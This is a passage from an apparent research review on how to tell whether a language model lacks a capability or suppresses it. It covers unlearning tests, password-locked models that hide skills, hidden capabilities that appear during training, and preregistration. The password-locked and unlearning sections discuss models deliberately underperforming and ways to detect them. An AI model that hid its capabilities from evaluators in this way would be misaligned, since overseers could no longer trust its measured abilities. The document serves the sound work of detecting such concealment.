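The evaluator can also estimate the total number of competition errors, including those the ablation missed. If c of the 180 errors come from competition, the ablation should restore 0.8c of those and 0.05(180 − c) of the others. Setting the sum to 84 gives c = 100. So competition probably explains about 100 of the errors, although the evaluator can identify only 74 of them with reasonable confidence.

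Applying either diagnosis to the whole batch would misdiagnose dozens of errors. The evaluator should next check whether the 52 errors have something in common, such as unusual verbs, because a shared feature may show where the model's ability to process negation ends.

### Trying the tests on models with a known history

In practice, rates like those in the example have to come from models whose training the researcher controlled. One model should never have learned the skill, and another should have learned it and then learned to favour a different response. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) describes an easier alternative to training the first model. The researcher asks an existing model about people invented for the test, because its training data can't contain facts about them.

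In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) built both kinds of model from GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B. The models learned the birthplaces of invented people, each born in one of 12 cities. Kaleem then trained some models to stop giving 48 of these answers but kept their lower layers fixed, so the facts remained encoded there. For comparison, Kaleem gave other models the original training without those 48 facts.

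The models' answers could hardly distinguish the two groups, with an AUC of 0.52 to 0.55 on the original questions and 0.51 to 0.58 on paraphrases. Tests of internal activations did much better. Kaleem then applied them to models treated with NPO and RMU, two common methods for removing knowledge. In this table, 0.5 means that the test can't tell a model from one that never learned the facts, and a value below 0.5 means that the model scores lower:

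| Test | Suppressed models | Qwen3 after NPO | Qwen3 after RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.81–0.91 | 0.54–0.62 | 0.50–0.54 |
| Logit lens, middle layers | 0.88–1.00 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning (train on half the facts, test on the rest) | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 |

All four tests detect the suppressed models, but they disagree about the RMU and NPO models. After RMU, the probe finds no trace of the facts, yet the model relearns them quickly. The relearning result for NPO is less convincing. All three runs were above 0.5, but with 48 facts a value of 0.6 could easily be chance. A test that passes a check on one kind of suppression therefore may not be reliable for other kinds.

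The last row shows why the third test must look for differences in both directions. In Qwen3, the right city had an average log-probability of −11.4 in the model that never learned it and about −70 in the suppressed models. If a person never appeared in a model's training data, the training could not have lowered the probability of that person's birthplace in particular. Some of the drop comes from general damage, since the suppressed models also gave lower probabilities to facts that no model had learned, but the drop was larger for the suppressed facts.

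Yang and Yeung found that testing models whose correct result is already known can also reveal a badly designed standard. They set fixed limits that a successfully treated model should meet, then applied them to models that had never learned the facts. These models should have passed, but only one in 45 did.

Their work also shows how too few controls can make a test useless. To look for leftover knowledge, they ranked the model's losses on supposedly forgotten facts against its losses on controls, which were facts it had never learned. With four facts of each kind, there are 70 ways to divide the ranks, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. Correcting for 20 models tested at once lowers the significance threshold to 0.05/20, or 0.0025, so the test could never give a significant result. Using 16 controls lowers the smallest p-value to 1/4,845, or about 0.0002. Even then, a negative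 result didn't show that the knowledge was gone. Of 322 treated models in which the test found no leftover knowledge, only 28 percent were statistically equivalent to a model that had never learned the facts.

Models known to have a hidden skill can also show how much effort to make before concluding that a skill is missing. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, a single worked solution was often enough to recover most of a hidden skill when the task called for a long answer. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, so a failure after ten would have been weak evidence that the skill was missing.

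The main weakness of this approach is that the results may depend on how the researchers hid the skill. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models the same unusual behaviours. The models showed each behaviour about equally often, but tests of their activations detected it much more easily in some than in others. Researchers usually build such test models by adding the behaviour after normal training, but mixing it into that training often made it harder to find. Detection rates from a purpose-built model may therefore be too optimistic.

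### Following a capability through training

Saved copies of one model from different stages of training avoid part of this problem, because nobody has to hide anything. In an early case, Park, Okawa and colleagues (*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, 2024) trained small image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which the models had never seen.

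With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs succeeded after about 8,000 training steps and others never did. Park and colleagues also tried adding or subtracting the internal components for a concept such as "blue", and exaggerating the colour values in the prompt. Both methods worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps onward.

Adding "blue" to a request for a blue circle partly pushes the model toward the answer. But the same edit failed in copies of the model saved earlier in training, so the edit alone couldn't produce the image. The model must have learned something around step 6,000 that made the edit work. Comparing against these earlier copies is better than comparing against a random edit because it tests the same push on the same network before the network has the capability.

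Park and colleagues replaced the part of an intermediate model that reads the prompt with the same part from the fully trained model, and ordinary prompts began to work at about the same stage as the other methods. This suggests that the model had the capability but had not yet learned to trigger it from the prompt. The study doesn't show that a rival was suppressing the right image, so the verdict would be "answer available but no rival shown". In a test with photographs of faces, the model never learned to produce women with hats from ordinary prompts, but interventions on its activations could make it do so. Park and colleagues suggest that generative models generally have such hidden capabilities, but their evidence comes from small image generators and mostly involves simple shapes.

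*Copying Before Suppression* followed language models through training and found an error caused by both a competing mechanism and a missing capability. The models had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Early in training, a 160-million-parameter Pythia model preferred "John" to "Mary" on 68 percent of prompts. Some attention heads were copying the repeated name. Replacing their outputs with averages from other prompts moved the logits 0.8 towards the right name, so these heads were a competing mechanism.

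However, the head that suppresses the repeated name in the fully trained model barely did so in the early model. In this model and two larger ones, transplanting the head's final parameters into the early version recovered 35 to 68 percent of the improvement from full training. The early model therefore had active copying heads and also lacked a component that would later oppose them. Finding the copying heads alone would have explained only part of the error.

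### What to report

Researchers should fix their pass marks before they see the results, because they can easily find a favourable analysis afterwards. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) analysed how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John, using 15,840 combinations of published settings. Fewer than half produced a conclusion, and two conclusions chosen at random disagreed 73 percent of the time. The most common conclusion was that the early layers were responsible, and the second most common was that the late layers were. Some of the disagreement was only about how many components were involved, but among results of equal size, 27 percent of pairs still disagreed about the layers. The study covers one model and one task.

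*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that a public commitment matters more when an experiment costs only a dollar, because researchers can more easily keep trying until something works. They can still explore, as long as they label it. For example, *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) lists every analysis as preregistered, exploratory, a pilot, or planned after the main results but before that analysis's own results. Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, registered 29 checks of a steering experiment and reported the six that failed. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) has a separate category, neither pass nor failure, for predictions that it couldn't score because a measurement failed its own check.

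Researchers should also report how many layers, heads and settings they searched, since the best of many results can look successful by chance. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, corrects for this by shuffling the labels, repeating the search over all layers and recording the best score each time. The real result has to beat those best scores.

Results for each question are more useful than totals. In the batch above, ten errors responded only to the ablation, which separate totals for the three tests couldn't have shown. Individual results also let other researchers apply a different threshold or check whether a restored answer was just a common word.

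Finally, a causal claim depends on assumptions. Lin and Liu's *Position* (2026), which is separate from the evaluation theory paper of the same name, recommends that researchers state these assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions were false. None of the 30 interpretability papers in its audit had a section on such assumptions, though the coders read only titles and abstracts. For an ablation, one assumption is that removing the competing mechanism didn't activate a pathway that was inactive in the original run.

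### Models that outsiders can only question

Researchers who can only send questions to a model can't weaken a competing mechanism inside it, so they can't reach the verdict "competition shown". They can still conclude that the right answer is available if some wordings reliably produce it.

If no wording of the questions elicits the capability, the verdict will usually be "unresolved". To call the capability absent, an investigator would need to show that the same questions can detect it in a model that suppresses it, which Kaleem's questions couldn't do.

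Token probabilities help if the developer provides them. Dingeto tested a password-locked model on questions it could answer only with the password and questions it couldn't answer at all. A detector based only on the model's outputs separated the two with an AUC of 0.85, because the model was less confident in its wrong answers to the first kind. A detector based on its activations reached 0.89. For a model trained differently, the figures were 0.65 and 0.72. As confidence in the wrong answers rose, the output-based detector's performance fell towards chance.
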